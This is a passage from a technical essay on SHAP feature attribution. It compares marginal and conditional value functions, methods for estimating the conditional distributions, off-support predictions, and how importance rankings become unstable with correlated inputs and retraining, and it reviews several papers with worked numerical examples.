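so it ignores the second thermometer. Marginal SHAP gives $a$ a score of 0.80, $c$ a score of 0.32 and $b$ a score of 0, where the score is mean absolute SHAP.

Under conditional SHAP, the share of $c$ is still $0.4c$, because $c$ is independent of the other inputs and the model adds its term to the rest. The shares of $a$ and $b$ change. For standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the expected value of $a$ given $b$ is $0.9b$. Without the term for $c$, the value function is $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{a\})=a$, $v(\{b\})=0.9b$ and $v(\{a,b\})=a$.

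| Order | Added by $a$ | Added by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | $a$ | 0 |
| $b$, then $a$ | $a-0.9b$ | $0.9b$ |
| Average | $a-0.45b$ | $0.45b$ |

The share of $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.45, which gives a score of $0.798\times0.45=0.36$. The share of $a$ has a variance of $1+0.45^2-2(0.45)(0.9)=0.3925$, which gives a score of 0.50. The conditional ranking is therefore $a$ (0.50), $b$ (0.36), $c$ (0.32), which places $b$ above $c$ even though the model uses $c$ and not $b$.

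The attributions for individual rows can be even stranger. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, the thermometers together leave the prediction at its average, yet $a$ gets −0.45 and $b$ gets 0.45. Revealing $b$ first raises the expected prediction to 0.9, and then revealing $a$ brings it back to 0.

For a general correlation $\rho$, the shares are $a-\rho b/2$ and $\rho b/2$.

| Correlation of $a$ and $b$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ |
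|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The unused thermometer overtakes $c$ once the correlation exceeds 0.8. It never overtakes $a$, but it draws level when the two readings are identical.

A conditional ranking also depends on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. If the analyst leaves out $b$ because the model doesn't use it, the score of $a$ returns to 0.80. If the table contains $a$ and two exact copies of it, each of the three gets $a/3$ and scores 0.27, so $c$ ranks first. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added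 body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received conditional credit, and the importance of the other features fell.

Adding the signed values of $a$ and $b$ within each row removes the disagreement, because the sum is $a$ under both rules and the pair scores 0.80. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, recommend grouping inputs this way, using clusters based on rank correlation. Grouping removes the disagreement completely here only because $c$ is independent of the pair. They put the 28 features of a boosted-tree classifier of mortgage default into twelve groups, and the two rules still ranked the groups very differently. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under marginal SHAP.

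### Is the credit for the unused input a mistake?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal value function. They treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish a property of the world, such as the temperature of a room, from the number fed into the model. Changing that number doesn't change the room, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the predictions over that distribution gives the marginal value function. Unlike the causal versions of SHAP, this argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

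Their simplest example is $f=x_1$ with two binary inputs that are always equal. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ the same share as $x_1$, either 1/4 or −1/4, although the formula doesn't contain $x_2$. This doesn't violate the null player property, because revealing $x_2$ first changes the expected prediction, so $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley's property applies to the value function, not to the model itself, which is what users care about.

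Sundararajan and Najmi state the users' requirement as a separate axiom, Dummy, under which a feature gets zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional SHAP violates this axiom. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with the values in a single reference row and has its own uniqueness theorem.

They also object to averaging over any distribution, marginal or conditional. In $f=x_1+x_2$, two independent inputs that both equal 2 get different attributions if their averages differ, even though the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the value further from its average does more to make the prediction unusual. That seems right if the goal is to explain a deviation from the average.

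Aas and colleagues instead want $v(S)$ to approximate the prediction when one knows only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the best approximation under squared error. Someone who knows that the second thermometer shows 2 should expect the first to show about 1.8, whereas marginal SHAP averages over all the first thermometer's possible readings. On this view, $b$ deserves credit because it is informative about the prediction. Much of the dispute is over what "known" means, since Janzing and colleagues treat a known feature as a number fed into the model, while Aas and colleagues treat it as a fact that an observer has learned.

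*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds that marginal SHAP can give different explanations for models that behave identically on all the data. If the two thermometers always give exactly the same reading, the three models below make the same prediction for every real row.

| Model | Marginal score of $a$ | Marginal score of $b$ | Conditional score of each |
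|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| $10a-9b$ | 7.98 | 7.18 | 0.40 |

These models fit the data equally well, so which one a network resembles may depend on how training happened to go. Frye and colleagues conclude that a model's formula can mislead about what the model depends on. However, if the first thermometer breaks and reads a degree too high, the first model is off by 1, the second is still correct and the third is off by 10. An engineer deciding which sensor to maintain therefore needs the marginal scores.

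The opposite is true for an auditor looking for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on changes in output when the recorded sex changes. The two networks made the same prediction on 98.5 percent of the data and had the same test accuracy. The marginal share of sex fell to zero, while the conditional shares of the two networks remained similar. The marginal result would wrongly reassure someone who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions. But a conditional share doesn't prove that a network reconstructs sex from other columns, since an input can get a share just by being correlated with one the network uses.

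If the model is accurate, conditional SHAP also describes relationships in the data. Suppose $f(x)$ equals the true average outcome for every $x$. Then $v(S)$ is the average outcome given the features in $S$, which is what the best possible model using only those features would predict. Any two such models therefore have the same conditional ranking. Frye and colleagues tested this with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Both sets of values were shares of accuracy, so the test doesn't directly cover mean absolute SHAP.

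Some of the experiments in the dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP are circular because they treat one of the two as the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues took 1,000 random sets of four columns from smartphone motion data, fitted a linear model to each, and measured how far both kinds of SHAP value were from the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. Marginal SHAP came closer because, for a linear model, that product is the marginal SHAP value. Aas and colleagues used exact conditional values as the truth in their simulations, and their conditional methods were the most accurate. These results show that the two quantities differ and how accurately software estimates them, but not which one to use.

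By 2020, Kumar and colleagues had suggested that having two rules, each with its own defect, is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based feature attribution. Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data", and that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. They support this with one test for each side.

The first used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because the log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

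The second test, which involves a regressor, is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so a gene that affects the response can have a coefficient of zero. Conditional SHAP gives such a gene some credit, but it also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect.

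Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a linear method that spreads weight over correlated inputs, let marginal SHAP find about as many of the genes. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours. Chen and colleagues leave open whether either approach would work beyond linear models, so their division by purpose is sensible but largely untested for neural networks.

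*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise, JBshap, whose value function depends on both the model's output and $p$, the probability density of the data. A feature is guaranteed a share of zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it, so the second thermometer might get a nonzero share. The shares add up to a difference in $f(x)p(x)$ instead of a difference in predictions, which makes them hard to interpret in the units of the target.

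### Estimating the conditional distributions

The thermometer example was easy because we knew the correlation and the shape of the distribution. In a real dataset, we have to estimate a separate conditional distribution for each coalition, and there may be no two rows with the same value for even one continuous feature. An analyst who wants conditional SHAP values therefore has to fit a model of the inputs as well as the target.

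Aas and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The simplest is to assume that the features are jointly normal with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Given the known features, the absent ones are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where the subscripts pick out the parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for known and absent features. With one known and one absent standard normal feature, this is just the correlation times the known value, as with $0.9b$. If the individual features are far from normal, a Gaussian copula first transforms each one to a normal shape, applies the same formula and transforms the results back.

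Their third method makes no assumption about the shape of the inputs' distribution. It gives each training row a weight that falls with its distance from the explained row, measured only on the known features, and averages the model's predictions using those weights. A bandwidth sets how fast the weights fall. If it is small, a few close rows dominate and the estimate is noisy. Increasing it gives distant rows more weight and moves the estimate towards marginal SHAP.

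This bias can change a ranking. In the thermometer example, a bandwidth of 0.1 standard deviations gives $b$ a score of 0.35, close to the exact 0.36. A bandwidth of 0.5 gives it 0.27, which ranks it below $c$, and more data would not correct this.

Close neighbours also become rare as the number of known features grows. Among 2,000 rows of independent, normally distributed features, about 160 lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean on a given feature, about 13 on two features, and about one on three. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal or copula method for larger ones. They chose the limit of three informally.

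They compared the methods on a boosted-tree regressor with ten skewed, dependent features, using exact conditional values as the reference:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal KernelSHAP | 1.18 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.18 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.53 |
| Joint normal distribution | 0.38 |
| Weighted rows | 0.31 |
| Weighted rows, then copula | 0.24 |
| Weighted rows, then normal distribution | 0.20 |

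TreeSHAP is a fast method for tree models. The version in this comparison was supposed to account for some of the dependence between inputs, but it did no better than marginal KernelSHAP. The best method still had a sixth of marginal KernelSHAP's error, which could easily reorder features with similar scores.

Sampling error in the estimated correlation can also change the ranking. Suppose the true correlation between the thermometers is 0.82, so that $b$ should rank just above $c$. If the analyst estimates the correlation from 100 rows, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, and $b$ falls below $c$ in roughly a quarter of samples. As with a shared background sample, explaining more rows doesn't reduce this error.

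For larger tables, Frye and colleagues use neural networks in two ways. The first is a generative model that learns to fill in plausible values for the absent features. An analyst can reuse it for any predictor trained on the same data. The second is a surrogate network $g$ that receives only the known features, with a special code in place of the absent ones, and learns to reproduce the original prediction by minimizing

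$$\mathbb{E}\bigl|f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

over random rows and coalitions. The function that minimizes this error is the conditional expectation, so $g$ estimates the value function directly.

On the LSD data, where the inputs are simple enough to compute the conditional values directly, the lowest possible error was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and marginal filling 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model as the generative model did. However, the analyst must train a new surrogate for each model to be explained.

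Frye and colleagues repeated each method ten times and found that the errors hardly varied. This is encouraging, but similar total errors don't imply similar rankings. A surrogate is a trained network, and retraining it with another random seed could give correlated features slightly different values, even though the network it explains has not changed.

### Predictions where there are no data

Marginal SHAP does not require a model of the inputs, but it uses predictions for *off-support points*, combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data. In real rows, the difference between the two thermometer readings has a standard deviation of 0.45. In composite rows that take $a$ from the explained row and $b$ from an unrelated background row, that standard deviation is 1.41. In about a third of these composites, the readings differ by more than they do in 99.7 percent of real rows.

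For $f=a+0.4c$ this does no harm, because the same known formula applies everywhere. But a neural network learns from training rows, and none of them has one thermometer reading 2 and the other −2. Its output there depends on its architecture, starting weights and training details. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal SHAP.

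They demonstrate the consequences in a simulation with 20 features that all measure the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In one row in a hundred, the first five features show the opposite value, which makes the row an outlier. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting unusual rows, found every outlier. A correct explanation should give the five largest SHAP values to the five features that break the pattern. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the features had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Composite rows mix features from rows with different hidden values, so many of them look like outliers whether or not the five features are known.

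Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which aren't available in practice. The simulation is good evidence that off-support predictions can cause errors in marginal SHAP, but it doesn't show that conditional SHAP would have done as well with estimated distributions.

In a second example, with real data, a neural network used eight measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to classify each animal as younger or older than the median age. The measurements included four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. Frye and colleagues averaged the signed SHAP values for the true class, which should show how much each measurement adds to accuracy. One measurement had a large negative share under marginal SHAP, as if the network would be more accurate without it, but none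 had one under conditional SHAP.

Janzing and colleagues would reply that a network's output at unusual inputs is still part of the network. That is a good answer if those inputs might occur in use, for example after a sensor fault. It is weaker for physically impossible combinations, because marginal SHAP then averages in predictions that nobody will ever need.

### When a score of zero does not mean unused

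Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that off-support predictions can make it unsafe to discard the lowest-ranked features, even when the marginal SHAP values are exact. In their main example, the data lie on a ring in the plane and the function varies with both coordinates along the ring, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring.

This function comes from linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. SHAP values are linear in the function's values, so after dividing the plane into a grid, requiring the SHAP value to be zero in every cell that contains data is a linear constraint. The program finds the function whose values differ most between two data points with the same second coordinate. It can choose the values off the ring freely.

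A case with four data points is small enough to check by hand. Let the rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ be equally common, and let the model be

$$f=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

In every row, one of the two inputs is zero, so the product term vanishes and the prediction equals $x_1$. The average prediction is 0. To explain the row $(1,0)$, marginal SHAP fixes $x_1=1$ and takes $x_2$ from the background. The prediction is 1 when $x_2=0$ and −3 when $x_2$ is 1 or −1, for an average of −1. Fixing only $x_2=0$ instead gives an average prediction of 0.

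| Order | Added by $x_1$ | Added by $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | −1 | 2 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |

The row $(-1,0)$ is the mirror image, and in the other two rows both SHAP values are zero. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, although $x_1$ alone determines the prediction in every row. Conditional SHAP gives the reverse, 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A correlation matrix would not reveal the problem, because the correlation between the two inputs is zero. Their only dependence is that each is zero whenever the other is not.

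Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears on the *extended support*, which contains every combination formed by choosing each feature's value separately from its own range. In the four-point example, it has nine points. A feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model does not depend on that feature there. At the point $(1,1)$, for example, $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2, which shows that the model uses it.

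The proof splits the SHAP value into two averages of value functions, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that don't. The second average doesn't depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first doesn't depend on the feature either. The difficult part is showing that this can happen only if the model doesn't depend on the feature.

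The remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently and use the shuffled rows as both the background and the explained sample. This requires no change to the SHAP software. In the four-point example, both inputs then score 0.5, so an analyst would no longer discard $x_1$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and one of them has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution. Then some function that doesn't use this feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, even if its values aren't close to the true SHAP values, with an extra term for how far its average is from its large-sample limit.

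The bound is loose. A constant prediction is within a mean squared difference of 0.25 of any function with values between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is useful only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. This requires a score below 0.0025 with ten features and below about 0.0003 with thirty.

For nonzero scores, the guarantee applies to the average over shuffled rows, few of which may be realistic. Suppose two columns are identical and have 100 equally common values. Only 1 percent of the shuffled combinations can occur in the data, so a mean squared difference of 0.001 over the shuffled rows could be as large as 0.1 over the real ones. The theorem also doesn't identify the replacement function, and it covers only one feature at a time.

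A high score after shuffling also doesn't mean that a feature is necessary. In the four-point example, $x_2$ still scores 0.5, though one could drop it without changing any prediction for a real row. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and offer shuffling as a correction for people who already use SHAP for this purpose. In the ten scientific papers they list as examples, researchers mostly focused on the top features and were careful about removing any. Shuffling has a clear disadvantage for reading the top of a ranking, because it moves even the explained rows off the support and makes the scores depend more on predictions that no data constrained.

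## Correlated inputs and retraining

If an analyst retrains a network with a different random seed, its accuracy may hardly change while its ranking does. Correlated inputs make this easy. Consider the regressors

$$f_k=a+k(a-b)=(1+k)\,a-k\,b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with unit variance and a correlation of 0.99. The two inputs are almost equal in every real row, so the term $k(a-b)$ is small. Its variance is $k^2(1+1-2\times0.99)=0.02k^2$. The marginal SHAP scores, however, depend on the two coefficients separately.

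| $k$ | Model | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Variance of the change from $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2a-b$ | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0 | $a$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | $0.5a+0.5b$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| −1 | $b$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| −2 | $-a+2b$ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.08 |

Changing $k$ from 0 to −1 moves all the credit from $a$ to $b$, but it changes the predictions by a term with a variance of only 0.02, compared with 1 for the predictions themselves. If the outcome is the average of $a$ and $b$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25, the models $f=a$ and $f=b$ both have a mean squared error of 0.255, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. The best possible model has an only slightly lower error of 0.250.

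Other inputs can change rank too. If we add a term $0.4c$, where $c$ is independent of $a$ and $b$, then $c$ scores 0.32 at every $k$. The order is $a$, $c$, $b$ at $k=0$ and $b$, $c$, $a$ at $k=-1$, so $a$ and $c$ swap places although they are uncorrelated. At $k=-0.5$, $c$ ranks last.

Conditional SHAP makes the gap between $a$ and $b$ much smaller, but their order still depends on $k$. At $k=0$ it gives $a$ a score of 0.411 and $b$ a score of 0.395, and at $k=-1$ the two scores are swapped.

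The value of $k$ in a fitted model depends partly on the training rows. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A least-squares fit to 100 rows ranks $b$ first in 39 percent of samples. This falls to 19 percent with 1,000 rows and 0.2 percent with 10,000. If the true coefficients are equal, $b$ ranks first in 50 percent of samples regardless of the number of rows.

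Least squares gives the same result every time on the same rows, but a network's result also depends on its random starting weights. The simplest case is a linear model trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes 20 percent of the error in the sum of the two weights, but only 0.1 percent of the error in their difference, because the difference hardly affects the predictions. After 100 steps, the sum has almost no error, while 90 percent of the initial error in the difference remains. Real networks are more complicated, but they also learn slowly in directions that barely affect the loss.

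Caraker and colleagues describe such a direction as a ridge in the loss. In a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and two inputs with correlation $\rho$, the coefficients can move a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)}$ along the ridge before the loss, measured relative to the noise, rises by $\varepsilon$. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly triples this distance.

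### The impossibility theorem

The same paper contains a theorem about rankings under these conditions. Each feature has an importance score in each model, such as its mean absolute SHAP value. A ranking is *faithful* if it agrees with the scores of each model it describes, *stable* if it is the same for every model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features without ties. By the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if two good models put some pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property, after the name statisticians use when many different models have nearly the same accuracy.

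To prove this, suppose $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$ in one model and $\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$ in another. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must then keep $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $k$ has the higher score in $f'$, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$. If the ranking placed $k$ above $j$ instead, it would not be faithful to $f$.

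The paper's definition of faithfulness is slightly too strict. It requires a ranking to put $j$ above $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher score, which contradicts stability even without completeness. The choice among three properties makes sense only if a faithful ranking may tie two inputs but never reverse their order. An analyst can then give up stability by reporting one model's ranking, or give up completeness by reporting ties.

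The proof is short because the condition contains most of the conclusion. If two models rank the inputs differently, one fixed list cannot match both. The theorem doesn't show how often rankings differ, since a single exception among a million models is enough to meet the condition.

Suppose that exchanging columns $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the training procedure treats all columns alike. Then every model that training can produce has an equally accurate and equally likely counterpart with the two columns' scores exchanged. If each run uses a new sample of data, each order occurs in half of all runs, apart from exact ties, so two independent runs disagree half the time. A single dataset nearly always favours one of the columns slightly, so retraining on the same rows can give a more consistent order that another sample would not reproduce.

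The argument applies equally to conditional SHAP and other importance measures. With boosted trees on the breast cancer data, more than 90 percent of feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance and under an approximation of SAGE, compared with 41 percent under SHAP.

### Correlated but not interchangeable

If one of two correlated inputs is much more useful than the other, nearly all good models will rank it higher, so correlation alone does not make their rankings differ. Caraker and colleagues tested this by training boosted trees on simulated data, varying both the correlation between two inputs and the difference between their true coefficients. The table gives the flip rates.

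| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The more correlated the inputs are, the larger the difference in usefulness must be for their ranking to be stable. The exact threshold is doubtful, because at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the flip rate was 48 percent in the paper's first set of runs but zero in its second.

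Their clearest real example of a stable ranking comes from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. In a table of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes three times as much to the predictions. The rankings were stable for this pair and for the two other correlated pairs in the table.

In the breast cancer table, mean area and mean concave points (a measure of dents in the outline of the cell nuclei) have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and their flip rate is only 2 percent. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which both measure the size of the largest nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate is 48 percent.

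To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a pair of features unstable if more than a tenth of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. At least one correlated pair was unstable in 68 percent of the datasets. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

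Part of that increase occurs because one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and a table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The unstable pair may also be near the bottom of the ranking, where few readers would care. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68 percent of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that.

Among tables with numerical targets, the share of unstable feature pairs varied widely. It was 1 of 28 for California house prices, 15 of 45 for the ten-feature diabetes table, and 643 of 2,850 for house prices in Ames, Iowa. These figures are also for boosted trees.

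### First-mover bias in boosted trees

A boosted-tree model is a sequence of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this sequential fitting can turn a chance event into a large difference in importance between two inputs that carry nearly the same signal. A tiny numerical difference decides which input the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the shared signal, and the remaining errors slightly favour further splits on the same input. This advantage accumulates over hundreds of trees.

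An idealized calculation in the impossibility paper puts the ratio of the two inputs' importance at $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the first input had 2.0 times as many splits as the others when each tree made a single split, and 1.3 times as many with trees of depth three. The formula therefore correctly predicts the direction of the imbalance between inputs but greatly overstates its size.

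In the boosting paper, Caraker and colleagues also measured stability for regressors. They simulated a linear outcome with 50 features in ten correlated groups, repeated each procedure 50 times, and computed the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings. When the correlation within groups was 0.9, the best of 30 tuned models scored 0.958. A single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, the lowest of all the methods. Averages over independently trained models scored about 0.977.

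They attribute the large model's result to its long sequence of trees. But this model also predicted less accurately, with a typical error of 0.73 compared with 0.61 for the best tuned model, and its rankings were already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated. A second experiment is more convincing because it varied only the number of trees. As they added trees, importance became steadily more concentrated within a correlated group, but not when they divided the same number of trees among independent models.

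Comparing models trained with different seeds can miss unstable rankings, because XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, produces the same model for every seed if each tree uses all the rows and columns. For the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues therefore fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the rows. They found that 45 of the 435 pairs of inputs had unstable rankings.

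### Retrained neural networks

A neural network's random starting weights can have an effect similar to that of the first tree. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and ranked the measurements with KernelSHAP. They then kept one network fixed and redrew the background rows 20 times.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate |
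|---|---|---|
| The network | 87% | 28% |
| A background of 50 rows | 11% | 3% |
| A background of 200 rows | 4% | 2% |

Worst perimeter and worst area had a flip rate of 40 percent between networks, but never changed order when only the background changed.

Only 21 of the 435 pairs have a correlation above 0.9, so near-duplicates make up a small part of the 380 unstable pairs. The example with $c$ suggests that other pairs are unstable partly because, when credit shifts within a correlated group, its members also swap ranks with features outside it.

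The 87 percent overstates the effect of the random seed alone, because in the paper's general set-up each seed also changes the split between training and test rows, a confound that Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. When they used the same split for every seed, the number of unstable pairs fell by more than a third for boosted trees, but they did not run this control for networks. If networks showed the same reduction, over half their pairs would still be unstable, far more than 11 percent, but this is a guess.

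Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on their two larger datasets, where redrawing the background data changed the explanations more than retraining did. Both results can be right because the studies differ in several important ways.

One difference is the amount of data. The breast cancer table has 569 rows, while the two larger datasets have about 36,000 training rows each. More data make it easier to tell correlated inputs apart. Each pass through a larger table also usually includes more training steps, which reduces the influence of the starting weights. A larger training table does not reduce the sampling error from using a background of 100 random rows.

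Another difference is that Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions, whereas Caraker and colleagues averaged over many rows. Averaging can cancel part of the background error, but not a shift of credit from $a$ to $b$ that occurs in every row. Finally, the larger datasets have only eight to ten features, so they can contain fewer groups of near-duplicates.

Training on increasingly large subsets of one table, with the same score and background size throughout, would show how much the amount of data matters. Until someone does this, it is not safe to assume that either source of variation is generally larger.

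Both comparisons used classifiers, and there is little direct evidence for neural-network regressors. Karamov and Karamov (2026), in *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*, trained seven models to predict the hardness of steel under a heavy load from a single indentation, which could be shallow. The 21 inputs include load, depth and the work done by the indenter, which rise together.

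Karamov and Karamov trained each model with five seeds. In the random forest, the same three inputs ranked highest every time and accounted for 87 percent of the total mean absolute SHAP value. In a network with hidden layers of 64, 8 and 64 units, the total was spread over more inputs, and the ranking varied more between seeds. The two models had similar errors on held-out indentations of the same steels (0.19 gigapascals for the forest and 0.21 for the network), so accuracy does not explain the difference. However, Karamov and Karamov describe the variation in ranking but do not quantify it, and each seed also changed the artificial rows they added to the training data.

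The forest had the steadier ranking but generalized worse. On a fourth steel not in the training data, its average error was 10.2 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the network.

Some of the networks in this study had fairly stable rankings too. Two of them predicted only a correction to the measured hardness, and a fixed formula then applied that correction. In the version with eight inputs, the same two inputs were among the top three for the correction in all five runs. In the version with all 21 inputs, the same input came first every time.

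### Averaging over models

One response to retraining variation is to train many models and average their importance scores. Caraker and colleagues call this DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The average describes the training procedure, not any particular model. If half the models are $f=a$ and half are $f=b$, each input's score averages 0.40, which is not its score in any model.

The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between their average scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between models. Averaging over $M$ independent models divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt M$, so the chance of the wrong order is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. For a 5 percent chance of error, $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ must be 1.645, which gives

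$$M\approx2.71\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

| Gap divided by standard deviation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 271 |

If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough.

The paper's summary says that averaging at least 25 models reduces the flip rate to below 1 percent. This figure comes from simulated data. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, averaging was much less effective:

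| Models averaged | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% |
| 25 | 29.8% |
| 50 | 0% |

Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models, so every selection of 50 different models contains all of them and gives the same average. The flip rate at 50 must therefore be zero, whatever the scores are, and is not evidence for their interpretation that the true order has emerged.

They estimate the gap for this pair at about 0.15 standard deviations, so a fresh set of 50 models would give the wrong order about 14 percent of the time, and two fresh sets would give different orders about a quarter of the time. The figure for 25 models is probably too low as well, because two random sets of 25 from a pool of 50 share half their models on average.

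The success on simulated data is also less impressive than it looks. The features within each group were interchangeable, so their order should have stayed at chance, 50 percent, even after averaging. The order probably became stable because all the models learned from the same simulated dataset, which by chance slightly favoured some features. Averaging over seeds would then produce that dataset's order, and a new dataset could give a different one.

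An experiment in the boosting paper supports this explanation. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much the data and the seeds each contributed to the variation in importance. For a single tuned model, they contributed about equally. Averaging reduced the variation due to seeds by 86 percent, but the variation due to data by only 31 percent. An averaged ranking can therefore stay nearly the same when the seed changes and still change when the model is retrained on new data.

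The DASH procedure in that paper trains 200 models with random settings, discards the inaccurate ones and selects up to 30 that use the features differently. On the simulated data, simply averaging 30 models with different seeds was just as stable. On the breast cancer data, the rank correlation between runs was 0.925 for DASH, 0.862 for simple averaging and 0.376 for a single tuned model.

The impossibility paper averages the models' finished scores, while the boosting paper averages the signed SHAP values in each row across models before taking absolute values. If half the models are $2a-b$ and half are $-a+2b$, averaging the scores gives 1.20 for each input. Averaging the signed values first gives 0.40 for each, because the opposite signs partly cancel.

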